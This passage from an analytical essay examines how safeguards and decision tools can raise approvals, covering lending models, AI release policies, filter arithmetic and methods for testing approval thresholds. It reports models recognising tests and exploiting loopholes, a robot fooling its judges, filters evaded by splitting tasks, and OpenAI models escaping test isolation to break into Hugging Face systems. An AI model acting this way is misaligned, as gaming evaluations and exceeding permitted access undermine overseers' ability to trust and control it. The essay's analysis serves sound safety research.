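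Research on these models mostly measures approvals, prices and defaults, and much less often whether borrowers end up better off. Lenders can even use more accurate predictions against borrowers. Jagtiani and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which mortgage algorithms had learned that women were less sensitive to price and charged them higher rates.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers paying the same interest rate. The lender's score, which did not take race into account, understated the risk for Black borrowers. The audit predicts that a score using race and gender would lower approval rates for Black applicants by more than 3 percentage points and raise them by about 1 point for white, Hispanic and Asian applicants. The lender would avoid some defaults, and so would some of the applicants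 it refused. Other refused applicants would lose a loan they could have repaid, and a default rate can't show whether they would lose more than the first group would gain.

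## Safeguards and the decision to release an AI system

Unlike a lender, which makes thousands of small decisions, an AI company makes only a few major releases a year, and each can reach millions of people. So the number of approvals matters less here than how capable the released systems are and who can use them. Safeguards can affect both. A company with a good filter may release a system it would otherwise have kept to itself, or make public a system it would otherwise have offered only to vetted customers.

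### From a dangerous capability to a release

The leading AI companies follow roughly the same steps. They test a new model for capabilities that could contribute to a disaster, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A model without such capabilities needs no special protection. Otherwise, the company adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and releases the model once it judges that risk to be low enough.

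The safeguards mostly leave the capability in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three ways to stop malicious users: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use to catch offenders early, and giving access only to trusted people. OpenAI adds that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability".

Several companies went through these steps in 2025. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. Some of these releases were probably marginal approvals, but outsiders can't tell how many because they don't know which models the companies would have held back without them.

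The tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A company that misses a dangerous capability won't add the safeguards for it. OpenAI tries to allow for this by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, and by treating the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

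### How low the residual risk has to be

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are the equivalents of OpenAI's document. None of the three companies gives a number for the residual risk it will accept.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for going ahead | Benefits justify the remaining risk | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Residual risk is at an "acceptable level" |
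| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| How rivals' models count | They can help to justify going ahead | They can justify weaker safeguards, under three conditions | They can lower the estimate of added risk |

Without a number, nobody can treat the limit as an allowance, the way some commanders treated the military cut-off, but outsiders also can't tell whether the approval threshold has moved. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says that OpenAI doesn't specify how much assurance its safeguards must provide, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

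OpenAI's safety group can recommend a release or ask for more evidence. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can recommend better ones or different terms of release, and it tries to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI is therefore likely to respond to a refusal by looking for a version that the group can approve. The planners in the opening example also looked for a version that would be approved, and came back with a smaller bomb.

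Google is the most explicit about scale, noting that a small private release may pose much less risk than a large public one. It may also accept weaker safeguards if people have rarely tried to misuse similar models. This could repeat the mistake made with the mortgage models, which were based on carefully screened loans. If attempts were rare because only trusted people had access, the low rate is a poor predictor of how often the public will try.

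Anthropic comes closest to weighing net benefit, since it has to explain why the benefits to the world justify the risks. But the people making this judgement work for the company that profits from the release. Anthropic publishes its main risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release, though it adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

All three companies take rivals into account. Google reasons that if another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, its own release is less likely to add much risk, because a criminal could use the other model. This may be right for any one release, but models have different weaknesses, so each may add a little risk. These risks can add up even while every company truthfully reports that its own share is small.

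OpenAI will weaken its safeguards in response to a rival only if it says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and stays more protective than the rival. This prevents OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards, but it lets the least careful company set the standard OpenAI must exceed. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. If comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic's board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the risk report.

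The companies have also changed their thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium risk". That limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so dropping it was a smaller change than it may seem. But OpenAI did replace a risk grade with a general judgement that the safeguards are sufficient. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now recommends stricter standards for the whole industry without committing to follow them on its own.

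### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Through Project Glasswing, the company let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

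The danger was real, though its size was uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws was a jump of about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice.

When a company sends flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, users with innocent questions still get an answer, so the company can set its filter to flag more requests. The remaining danger comes from harmful requests that the filter passes to the stronger model. An attacker may be able to get past the filter by splitting a job into steps that look harmless. Anthropic doesn't promise that such defences will hold. It expects to keep its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons up to its recommended standard, but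 says it can't guarantee that even these will stop attackers who keep adapting.

This looks more like a marginal approval than most releases do, because Anthropic had shown two months earlier that it would restrict such a model. If a good filter was the only thing missing in April, the filter made the public release possible. But Fable 5 was a different model, the selected organisations had time to fix some flaws, and rivals may have been catching up. Anthropic may also have always planned to release a model of this class once its safeguards were ready.

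The Responsible Scaling Policy is little help in judging the decision. The July 2026 version has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has none for hacking, so it sets no specific standard for the safeguards on a model with Fable 5's abilities.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI has thresholds for hacking capability. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. For the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI said in 2025 that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, which it had not yet written. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

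By August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Some of its models had also got past the controls that isolated them during a test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

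OpenAI responded by tightening its controls. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead and that the company was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI described stronger safeguards for the release and has since made the model public.

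OpenAI therefore developed its safeguards for the Critical level while a particular model awaited release. A detailed standard would have been hard to write much earlier, before anyone had such a model to study. But people who know which product has to meet a standard have a reason to choose a standard that the product can meet.

### ChatGPT's relaxed restrictions

Companies rarely say openly that a new safeguard lets them remove an old one. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He wrote that OpenAI now had new tools and had dealt with the serious issues, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He promised a version with more personality within weeks, and erotica for verified adults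 in December.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was roughly 1.2 million of ChatGPT's about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that its updated model gave inadequate answers 65% to 80% less often in conversations about mental health. It released the version with more personality in November but did not release the erotica in December.

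By the break-even rule, if the rate of inadequate answers falls by 65% to 80%, such conversations would have to become about three to five times as common to bring the total number of inadequate answers back to its earlier level. That is a wide margin if OpenAI's estimates hold in ordinary use. But the estimates measure only the quality of answers, and a warmer chatbot could cause harm in other ways, such as if lonely users come to depend on it. Altman's statement is good evidence that a safeguard led a company to loosen its rules, but not that more people were harmed as a result.

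### What happens when a filter allows a wider release

Suppose a company offers a model to 10,000 vetted users. Each month 0.01% of them, or one user, makes a harmful request, which succeeds because the company has no filter. The company then builds a filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests, and it opens the model to 10 million members of the public. Each month 0.1% of them make a harmful request.

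| | Vetted users | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harmful requests per month | 1 | 10,000 |
| Share blocked | 0% | 90% |
| Successful harmful requests | 1 | 1,000 |
| Successful requests per 10,000 users | 1 | 1 |

A harmful request is now a tenth as likely to succeed, but users of the public release are ten times as likely to make one, so the harm per user hasn't changed. Total harm has grown a thousandfold because the public release has a thousand times as many users.

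If a system receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, the filter would have to block 99.99% of them to let through only one. Blocking 99.9% or 99% could also look excellent in a company's report, but would let through ten or 100 a month.

Telling them apart also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a filter misses no more than one request in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 varied attempts without a failure. Even that would cover only the kinds of attack the testers had thought of.

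In the example, each attacker gets one attempt a month. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who tries seven times has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company monitors requests and bans people after three are blocked, the chance falls to 27%, provided they can't open another account.

Not every successful request would lead to an attack. If one in a thousand did, the public release would cause about one attack a month, compared with one every 83 years among the vetted users. Some attackers would have found help elsewhere, though. If half of them could have used another company's model, the public release would add only about 500 successful requests a month.

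The wider release may not be a mistake, since 10 million people also benefit from the model. If the average member of the public gained as much as the average vetted user, benefits would grow a thousandfold too. But the benefit per user is likely to fall, because a company would probably give access first to the people with the most to gain, such as security teams at hospitals and banks.

### The dangerous valley

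A company may release an AI system even when doing so is bad for society, because the company bears only part of the possible harm. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the "dangerous valley" problem. Even a selfish company won't release a very unsafe system, and releasing a very safe one is good for almost everyone. A system between these extremes can be safe enough for the company to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for everyone else.

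Suppose a release would bring the company $10 billion and the rest of society another $10 billion. A catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion, of which the company would bear $100 billion.

| Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected gain from release | Does it release? | Society's expected gain, including the company's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | –$5 billion | No | $0 |
| 5% | $5 billion | Yes | –$30 billion |
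| 1% | $9 billion | Yes | $10 billion |

The company releases the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 2%. Safety work that lowers the chance from 15% to 5% therefore leaves society $30 billion worse off, because the company then releases the system. Further work that lowers the chance to 1% makes the release worthwhile for society. If the chance had started at 8%, the company would have released the system anyway, and every improvement would have helped.

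The system's capability is fixed here, unlike in Trammell's model, where the developer responds to safety work by building a more powerful system. The company also knows the risk, but Guest and colleagues point out that a company may enter the valley by accident if it overestimates its safeguards. They add that regulators can make the same kind of mistake, and that the problem can arise earlier, when a company decides whether to start or continue training a model.

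Guest and colleagues are somewhat more worried about a false sense of security, though they don't claim a rigorous ranking of the problems. One of their examples is a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. A safeguard can also make current systems look safe when the same method won't work on more powerful ones. They suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not fix the strange behaviour of its early Bing chatbot before release, because the episode alerted people to the problem without doing much harm.

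They still think work on making AI systems do what their developers intend is extremely valuable, and they expect that governments and developers can manage these problems well enough for this work to do much more good than harm.

### Whether a safeguard only postpones failure

The argument about the climber's chalk in *AI Safety* is more radical. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne build it on four premises:

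1. AI will eventually fail badly, for example in an event that kills 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

The philosophers' argument implies that people should not make AI safer. They present it as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is wrong. They don't apply it to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

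Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. The philosophers reply that safeguards always depend on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing all damage takes far more precision than causing some. They add that even if AI helps build the safeguards, a short period in which the danger outpaces safety could be enough for a disaster.

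Whether failure is certain depends on how the risk changes over time. With a constant 1% chance each year, a failure will happen eventually. If the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of a failure ever happening is only about 2%. Fallible people and equipment may keep the yearly risk from falling below some minimum, and any fixed minimum makes failure certain eventually. But if that minimum is one in a million, the average wait is a million years, and people could enjoy the benefits of AI in the meantime.

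Another reply, which challenges the second premise, is to limit the damage when a failure comes. The philosophers doubt that such measures can keep up with more powerful AI, and think the measures may also delay the first failure. But they accept that some measures make a failure both less likely and less harmful. If the climber had handles on the rock, she would be less likely to fall and could grab one on the way down, so the climb "could be a great idea" even though it took her higher. Some release safeguards also do both. A company that monitors use and keeps the model on its own computers can catch misuse early and withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

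It may also be a mistake to focus on the first failure. The philosophers imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and suppose that only the village can be saved. Saving it means that the first successful attack is larger, but it is obviously the right thing to do. They answer that an AI catastrophe is less certain than the attacks in this story, and that making AI look safe could attract more money and so make the catastrophe happen sooner.

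The argument's strongest practical point is that safeguards can hide small failures that people would have learned from. OpenAI added expensive monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and might not have done so if stronger safeguards had stopped the break-in without anyone noticing. This is a reason to record and study the attacks that safeguards block, rather than remove the safeguards.

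### Agents whose actions can be undone

Some safeguards reverse mistakes. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) consider AI agents that act on someone's behalf, such as an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat and sends documents to the letting agency. They propose that each permission the agent receives include instructions for undoing the action, where possible, in case a later step fails.

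Before acting, such an agent can estimate how likely the action is to match the user's wishes and ask for confirmation if it is unsure, but users get tired of these questions. Bhatia and Neuman warn that once mistakes are easy to undo, developers may let agents guess more often instead of asking. The developer gets a smoother product, while others bear much of the harm from the extra mistakes.

For example, suppose an agent gets 20 of every 1,000 actions wrong, and a new undo feature reverses 90% of its mistakes, leaving two. The developer then lets the agent guess more often, and it makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 actions. If the feature still reverses 90% of them, ten remain, and users are better off than they were without it. But if the extra mistakes are harder to reverse and the feature reverses only 80% of the 100, 20 remain, as many as before the feature was added. Some actions, such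 as sending a private email that someone has already read, can't be undone at all.

Bhatia and Neuman call this a hypothesis and have not measured it in working systems. They still want the undo feature, but think each reversal should count against the agent's record.

### The case for releasing with safeguards

A restricted release leaves out many people who could use the model well. OpenAI argues that AI can help defenders find and fix security flaws on a previously impossible scale, and that defenders have a brief "defender's window" before attackers catch up. A programme for selected organisations can protect the most important systems, but it is likely to miss many small companies and the volunteers who maintain widely used software. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells these models, but security does depend on people outside a small group of large organisations.

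Companies might also release their models without adequate safeguards. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists reasons why decision-makers might deploy a dangerous system, including power for themselves or their country and the wish to prevent someone else from deploying one first. They may also not believe that the system is dangerous. If a company would have released its model without a safeguard, adding one reduces harm without making the release more likely.

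The filter example shows how likely this has to be. An unfiltered public release would lead to 10,000 successful harmful requests a month, compared with 1,000 for a filtered release and one for the vetted users. Let q be the chance that the company would have released the model to the public without a filter. If having the filter makes a public release certain, it reduces expected harm when:

q × 10,000 + (1 − q) × 1 > 1,000

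This is true if q is more than about 10%. For a filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests, q only has to be more than about 1%. So even a fairly weak filter is worth having unless the company was very unlikely to release the system without it.

Some companies do hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but perhaps only for a while. Suppose the company in the example would have restricted its model to vetted users for six months and then released it to everyone without a filter. Releasing it immediately with the 90% filter adds about 6,000 successful harmful requests over those six months. After that, the filter prevents 9,000 a month, which offsets the earlier increase within the seventh month. If the company would have kept the model restricted permanently, the filtered release adds 999 successful harmful requests every month the model stays public.

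## Testing whether a tool has lowered the bar for approval

Outsiders can do little more than guess what an AI company would have released without its filter, but an office that makes hundreds of similar decisions can learn much more about how its own tool affects approvals. The easiest tests use records the office already has, so an evaluator would normally run them before setting up an experiment.

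### Comparing estimates with outcomes

The natural first test is to compare the harm the tool predicted for approved decisions with the harm that followed. The actual harm will usually be higher, even if the tool is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that people who choose the options with the best estimates tend to pick ones whose errors make them look better than they are.

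Suppose the true harm of an office's proposals follows a normal distribution with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The tool's estimates have a random error with a standard deviation of 4. The variance of the estimates is 3² + 4² = 25, of which only 9, or 36%, comes from real differences between proposals. When an estimate is below the average, the approver should therefore expect the true harm to be only 36% as far below it:

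expected harm = 10 + 0.36 × (estimate − 10)

If the approval threshold is 8, a case with an estimate of 5 seems to pass easily, but its expected harm is 8.2, which is over the threshold.

With that threshold, the approver allows about 34% of proposals. The approved proposals have an average estimated harm of 4.7 and an average true harm of 8.1. Selection alone produces this gap, even if the tool is unbiased and the staff are honest. Harm well above the corrected figure, such as an average of 10 for cases with an estimate of 5, would be a sign of a further problem.

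To find the correction in practice, the evaluator can plot actual harm against the estimate for approved decisions and fit a straight line. In the example, the line would be 6.4 + 0.36 × estimate, which is the same formula rearranged. Leaving out refused decisions doesn't distort the line if approvers went by the estimate alone. If they also refused cases that looked dangerous for reasons the tool missed, the line will underestimate harm once they start approving such cases.

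An office that can't observe outcomes can ask a second analyst to estimate the approved cases again without seeing the first figure. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that the second estimate will be right on average if it is unbiased and its errors are independent of the first. In the example, the second estimates would average 8.1. But two analysts who use the same outdated map will make the same mistake, and comparing their estimates won't reveal it.

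An approver who wants to allow an expected harm of up to 8 should approve only proposals with an estimated harm of up to about 4.4, which would cut approvals from 34% of proposals to 13%. Such corrections are already used commercially. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta has tested on product experiments. The changes Meta chooses to launch tend to have inflated results in these experiments.

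Their method adjusts the correction for each experiment, which matters when some estimates are less reliable than others. In the example, if the error were 1 instead of 4, the approver would allow 26% of proposals, with an average harm of 6.5. The less accurate tool leads to more approvals and more harm per approval. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the same problem with any fixed limit on raw scores. In a military setting, such a limit could lead commanders to approve more strikes in the places they know least about. The number of approvals rises with the error only when the threshold is stricter than the average case, as it is here.

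This test depends on a full count of the harm. If half the harm went unrecorded, the outcomes in the example would average about 4, and the tool would seem slightly too cautious. The test shows how much harm the approver really accepts, which is 9.3 for a case exactly at the threshold of 8. It can't show whether approvals have changed, because approvers may have accepted just as much harm before they had the tool.

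### Looking for estimates just below the threshold

People who want a proposal approved may adjust its estimate until it falls below the threshold. An evaluator can check for this by counting the proposals in a narrow band on each side of the threshold. The two counts should normally be about equal. If 80 proposals fall within half a unit of the threshold, usually between 31 and 49 of them would be below it by chance, so a count of 60 would need an explanation.

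A more elaborate version, the McCrary test, fits a curve to the number of cases on each side of the threshold and checks for a jump there. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) recommends the simple count as a supplement to this test.

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examines a poverty score that determined who could receive welfare benefits in Colombia. A sharp break appeared in the scores at the eligibility threshold when local officials received the formula, and it was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. The timing makes the evidence of manipulation much stronger. An evaluator can likewise check whether a cluster of scores appeared after staff learned the threshold or how the tool worked.

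The count has to include proposals that the approver refused or that planners withdrew. If an office keeps only its approvals, almost every estimate on file will be below the threshold, and the estimates will seem to cluster there whatever the staff did.

A real cluster can have innocent causes. Planners who switch to smaller bombs until the estimate passes are using the tool as intended. They may also stop improving a plan once it passes, or drop plans that narrowly fail. Whole-number estimates bunch together anyway, so researchers have developed separate tests for them, including one in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026).

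Even honest revisions can lower the estimate more than the harm. In Smith and Winkler's example of three equally good options, the best-looking estimate is too favourable by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With the error of 4 used above, a planner who tries three equally harmful plans and submits the one with the lowest estimate will understate its harm by 3.4 on average. The problem shrinks when the options really differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) gives a figure of 0.54 for options one standard deviation apart, instead of 0.22.

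Outcomes can help separate these explanations. If planners made their plans safer, the harm from cases just below the threshold should fit the line from the earlier test. If the harm is well above the line, the revisions reduced the estimates more than the harm. Less careful checking could also cause this, as with mortgages to borrowers with credit scores just above 620, so the result doesn't prove that anyone changed the figures dishonestly.

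Finding no cluster is weak evidence that the bar hasn't dropped. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) points out that the test needs extra assumptions, such as everyone pushing scores in the same direction. If some planners lower their estimates to avoid asking a superior while nervous colleagues raise theirs to get a superior's signature, the two could cancel out. The test also misses an approver who has become more willing to accept risk, because that change doesn't produce a cluster.

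### Giving old refusals to new reviewers

A more direct test is to see whether reviewers would now approve cases that were refused before the tool arrived. The evaluator removes the old decision from each file, adds the tool's estimate to a random half of the files, and gives them all to reviewers who haven't seen them before.

Suppose there are 100 cases in each half, and reviewers approve 20% without the tool and 35% with it. The difference is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is:

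√(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100) = 0.062

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 3 to 27 points. The tool probably increases approvals, but the true effect could be tiny or could more than double them. Halving the width of the interval would take about 400 cases in each half.

The half without the tool is essential because reviewers often disagree about the same case. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. These figures imply that each committee also accepted about one in six of the papers the other rejected. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports similar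 results for 2021. An evaluator who gave the tool to every reviewer would see 35% of old refusals approved, and might attribute all of those approvals to the tool when 20% of the old refusals would have been approved without it.

Reviewers may be stricter if they guess that every case is an old refusal. The evaluator can prevent this by mixing in cases that the original approvers allowed. Because the outcomes of those cases are known, they also help show whether the tool has improved reviewers' judgement or lowered their standards.

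Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. Let H be the share of safe cases that reviewers approve and F the share of harmful cases they approve. Z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Then:

ability to tell cases apart: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

strength of evidence required: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

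The table gives a made-up result for a set of cases of which half are safe.

| | Safe cases approved | Harmful cases approved | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 50% | 10% | 70% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| With the tool | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

Reviewers are exactly as accurate with the tool as without it, and no better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. But they require much less evidence to approve a case, and they approve five times as many harmful cases. Measuring only accuracy would not reveal this change.

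Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a milder version of this in an experiment with 290 people. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, and most had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation required less evidence to say yes. Their decision criterion, c, was lower by 0.19 to 0.34. People who explored the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation showed no significant change. Knowing more about the task improved people's performance but didn't protect them from the shift. The participants were solving word puzzles online, so the effect may be much larger or smaller among professional approvers.

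A tool can also make people require more evidence. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, dental radiologists looked for early tooth decay with and without AI. With AI, they found 70% of the decay instead of 78%, and correctly cleared 94% of healthy surfaces instead of 91%. By the formulas above, d′ barely changed, from 2.11 to 2.08, while c rose from 0.28 to 0.52. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the result is only suggestive.

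Re-review has other weaknesses. Nobody gets hurt if a reviewer makes a mistake, and the file may leave out things the original approver heard in conversation. If a few reviewers each judge many cases, the true uncertainty is larger than the simple formula gives. The test also covers only old proposals, so it misses any increase in the number or riskiness of new ones.

In a similar test, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), doctors each judged four written cases and received AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. This allows a direct comparison of decisions made with and without advice, but as in the Dane County trial, advice on some cases could affect decisions on the others.

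### Randomising who gets the tool

To measure actual harm, the evaluator needs a trial in live use. In the simplest design, approvers see the tool on a random half of cases. Suppose they allow 40 of 100 cases without the tool, and four of those do serious harm. With the tool, they allow 60 of 100, and ten do serious harm. The two groups of cases were alike to begin with, so the tool has led to 20 more approvals, including six more that do serious harm.

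If the tool only added approvals and reversed none, 30% of the approvals it added did harm, compared with 10% of the others. The evaluator can work this out without knowing which approvals the tool added or what would have happened in the refused cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* uses this kind of comparison to deal with the missing outcomes in the Dane County bail trial. With only 100 cases in each group, though, the six extra harmful approvals could easily be due to chance, and an office where serious harm is rare may need thousands of cases to detect a difference.

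A trial that shows the tool in only half of cases can also misestimate the effect of using it in all of them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* models a judge who follows a score only after seeing it often enough. If an approver starts to rely on a tool only when it appears in more than 60% of cases, a trial that shows it in half will find no effect, even though full adoption could have a large one.

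In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decision-making and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour as they got used to the tool. They propose randomising the decision-makers instead of the cases. Some decision-makers would always have the tool, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose it at different times.

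For example, suppose the approval rates after a year are:

| Approver's experience of the tool | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 20% |
| Has just received it | 25% |
| Has had it all year | 35% |
| Had it all year and has just lost it | 28% |

The tool raises approvals by 5 points at first, and by another 10 as people get used to it. A week-long trial would miss most of the effect. Taking the tool away removes only 7 of the 15 points, so approvers keep some of their new habits. Wang and Baiocchi apply these comparisons to the quality of outcomes, but the same comparisons work equally well for approval rates.

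The design needs many approvers. Wang and Baiocchi illustrate it with 20 people over five periods. A small office might do better to give the tool to a random half of its approvers and compare the two halves. Wang and Baiocchi also suggest running the tool in the background when approvers can't see it, so that the evaluator can find the cases in which its estimate might have changed the decision.

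If an office can't withhold the tool, it may be able to vary the estimate approvers see. Showing them a figure known to be wrong would be unethical. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* by building two similarly accurate models for a selective US university. They randomly chose which model's score admissions officers would see for each of 19,545 applications. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Among these applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which was not statistically significant.

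That result doesn't rule out a large effect. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the confidence interval reaches about 1.1 percentage points, so the higher score could have increased admissions by up to about a quarter. The university also didn't use the score as a threshold. An office that approves everything below a written limit will probably respond more strongly to a change in the score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

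### Introducing the tool at different times

An organisation with several offices can introduce the tool in one before another, ideally in a random order. The evaluator then compares the change in the first office with the change in the one still waiting. Suppose the offices report these monthly figures:

| | First office, before | First office, with the tool | Waiting office, before | Waiting office, later |
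|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved decisions | 40 | 60 | 40 | 44 |
| Harm per decision | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Total harm | 200 | 240 | 200 | 220 |

Based on the waiting office, the first office would probably have reached 44 approvals and a total harm of 220 without the tool. The tool therefore seems to have cut harm per decision by 20% but raised total harm by about 9%, because approvals are 36% higher than they would have been. As with the strikes in Somalia, this is visible only if the number of decisions and the harm per decision are recorded separately. Real figures would vary from month to month, and two offices are too few to rule out some other local change as the cause.

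*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used a delay of this kind on Change.org. Users in the US, Britain and Canada got full access to an AI writing tool 11 weeks before users in Australia. Introducing the tool changed the petitions but not their results. An office that tracked only its harm estimates could report an improvement even though the people at risk were no safer.

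The comparison works only if the offices would have changed in the same way without the tool. An office that volunteers to adopt it first may already be growing faster or be keener to approve. Rules and staffing also have to stay the same, or change in every office at once.

When many offices adopt the tool on different dates, standard calculations may use early adopters as a comparison for later ones. If approvals in the early offices are still rising because of the tool, the calculation counts part of that rise as normal and understates the tool's effect. *When Less Is More* (2026), a study of a company that changed its targets for AI use branch by branch, warns that standard estimates can be sensitive to differences of this sort. The evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing each office only with those that have not yet received the tool.

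### What to record before adoption

All of these comparisons depend on knowing how approvers behaved before they had the tool. An office should start keeping the following records at least several months in advance:

- every proposal, including those that planners withdrew, with its full file and the decision
- the reason for each refusal, especially whether it was expected harm or a lack of money or staff
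- each version of the harm estimate, with its date and author
- the harm that followed each approval, which someone other than the approver should count in the same way before and after adoption
- approvers' own estimates of harm for a random sample of cases
- any change in the approval rules, the staff or the workload

The office can also run the tool during this period without showing its results to decision-makers. If the office refused 50 proposals because of their expected harm and the tool would have put 30 of them below the threshold, those 30 are the most likely marginal approvals, and the office can examine them before anyone acts on the tool's advice.

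Green and Chen's experiment suggests that approvers can't reliably supply this information later. If an office has already adopted a tool but kept the files on its old refusals, it can still give them to reviewers who have never used the tool.

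## Setting approval rules and safeguards that allow for this effect

An office can keep a tool that leads to extra approvals and change its rules for approving decisions. Ideally, it makes this change before the tool arrives, when nobody yet depends on the extra approvals.

| Rule | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Judge need and benefit before seeing the harm estimate | A low estimate becomes a reason to approve |
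| Fix the approval threshold before adding safeguards | People relax the threshold to suit the safeguard |
| Use a cautious estimate | Estimates are too low |
| Limit total harm as well as harm per decision | Extra or riskier approvals add up |
| Widen use in stages | A mistaken estimate does damage on a large scale |
| Pause and review after serious harm | The same mistake happens again |
| Make the approver bear some of the cost | The harm falls on other people |

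### Judging the benefit first

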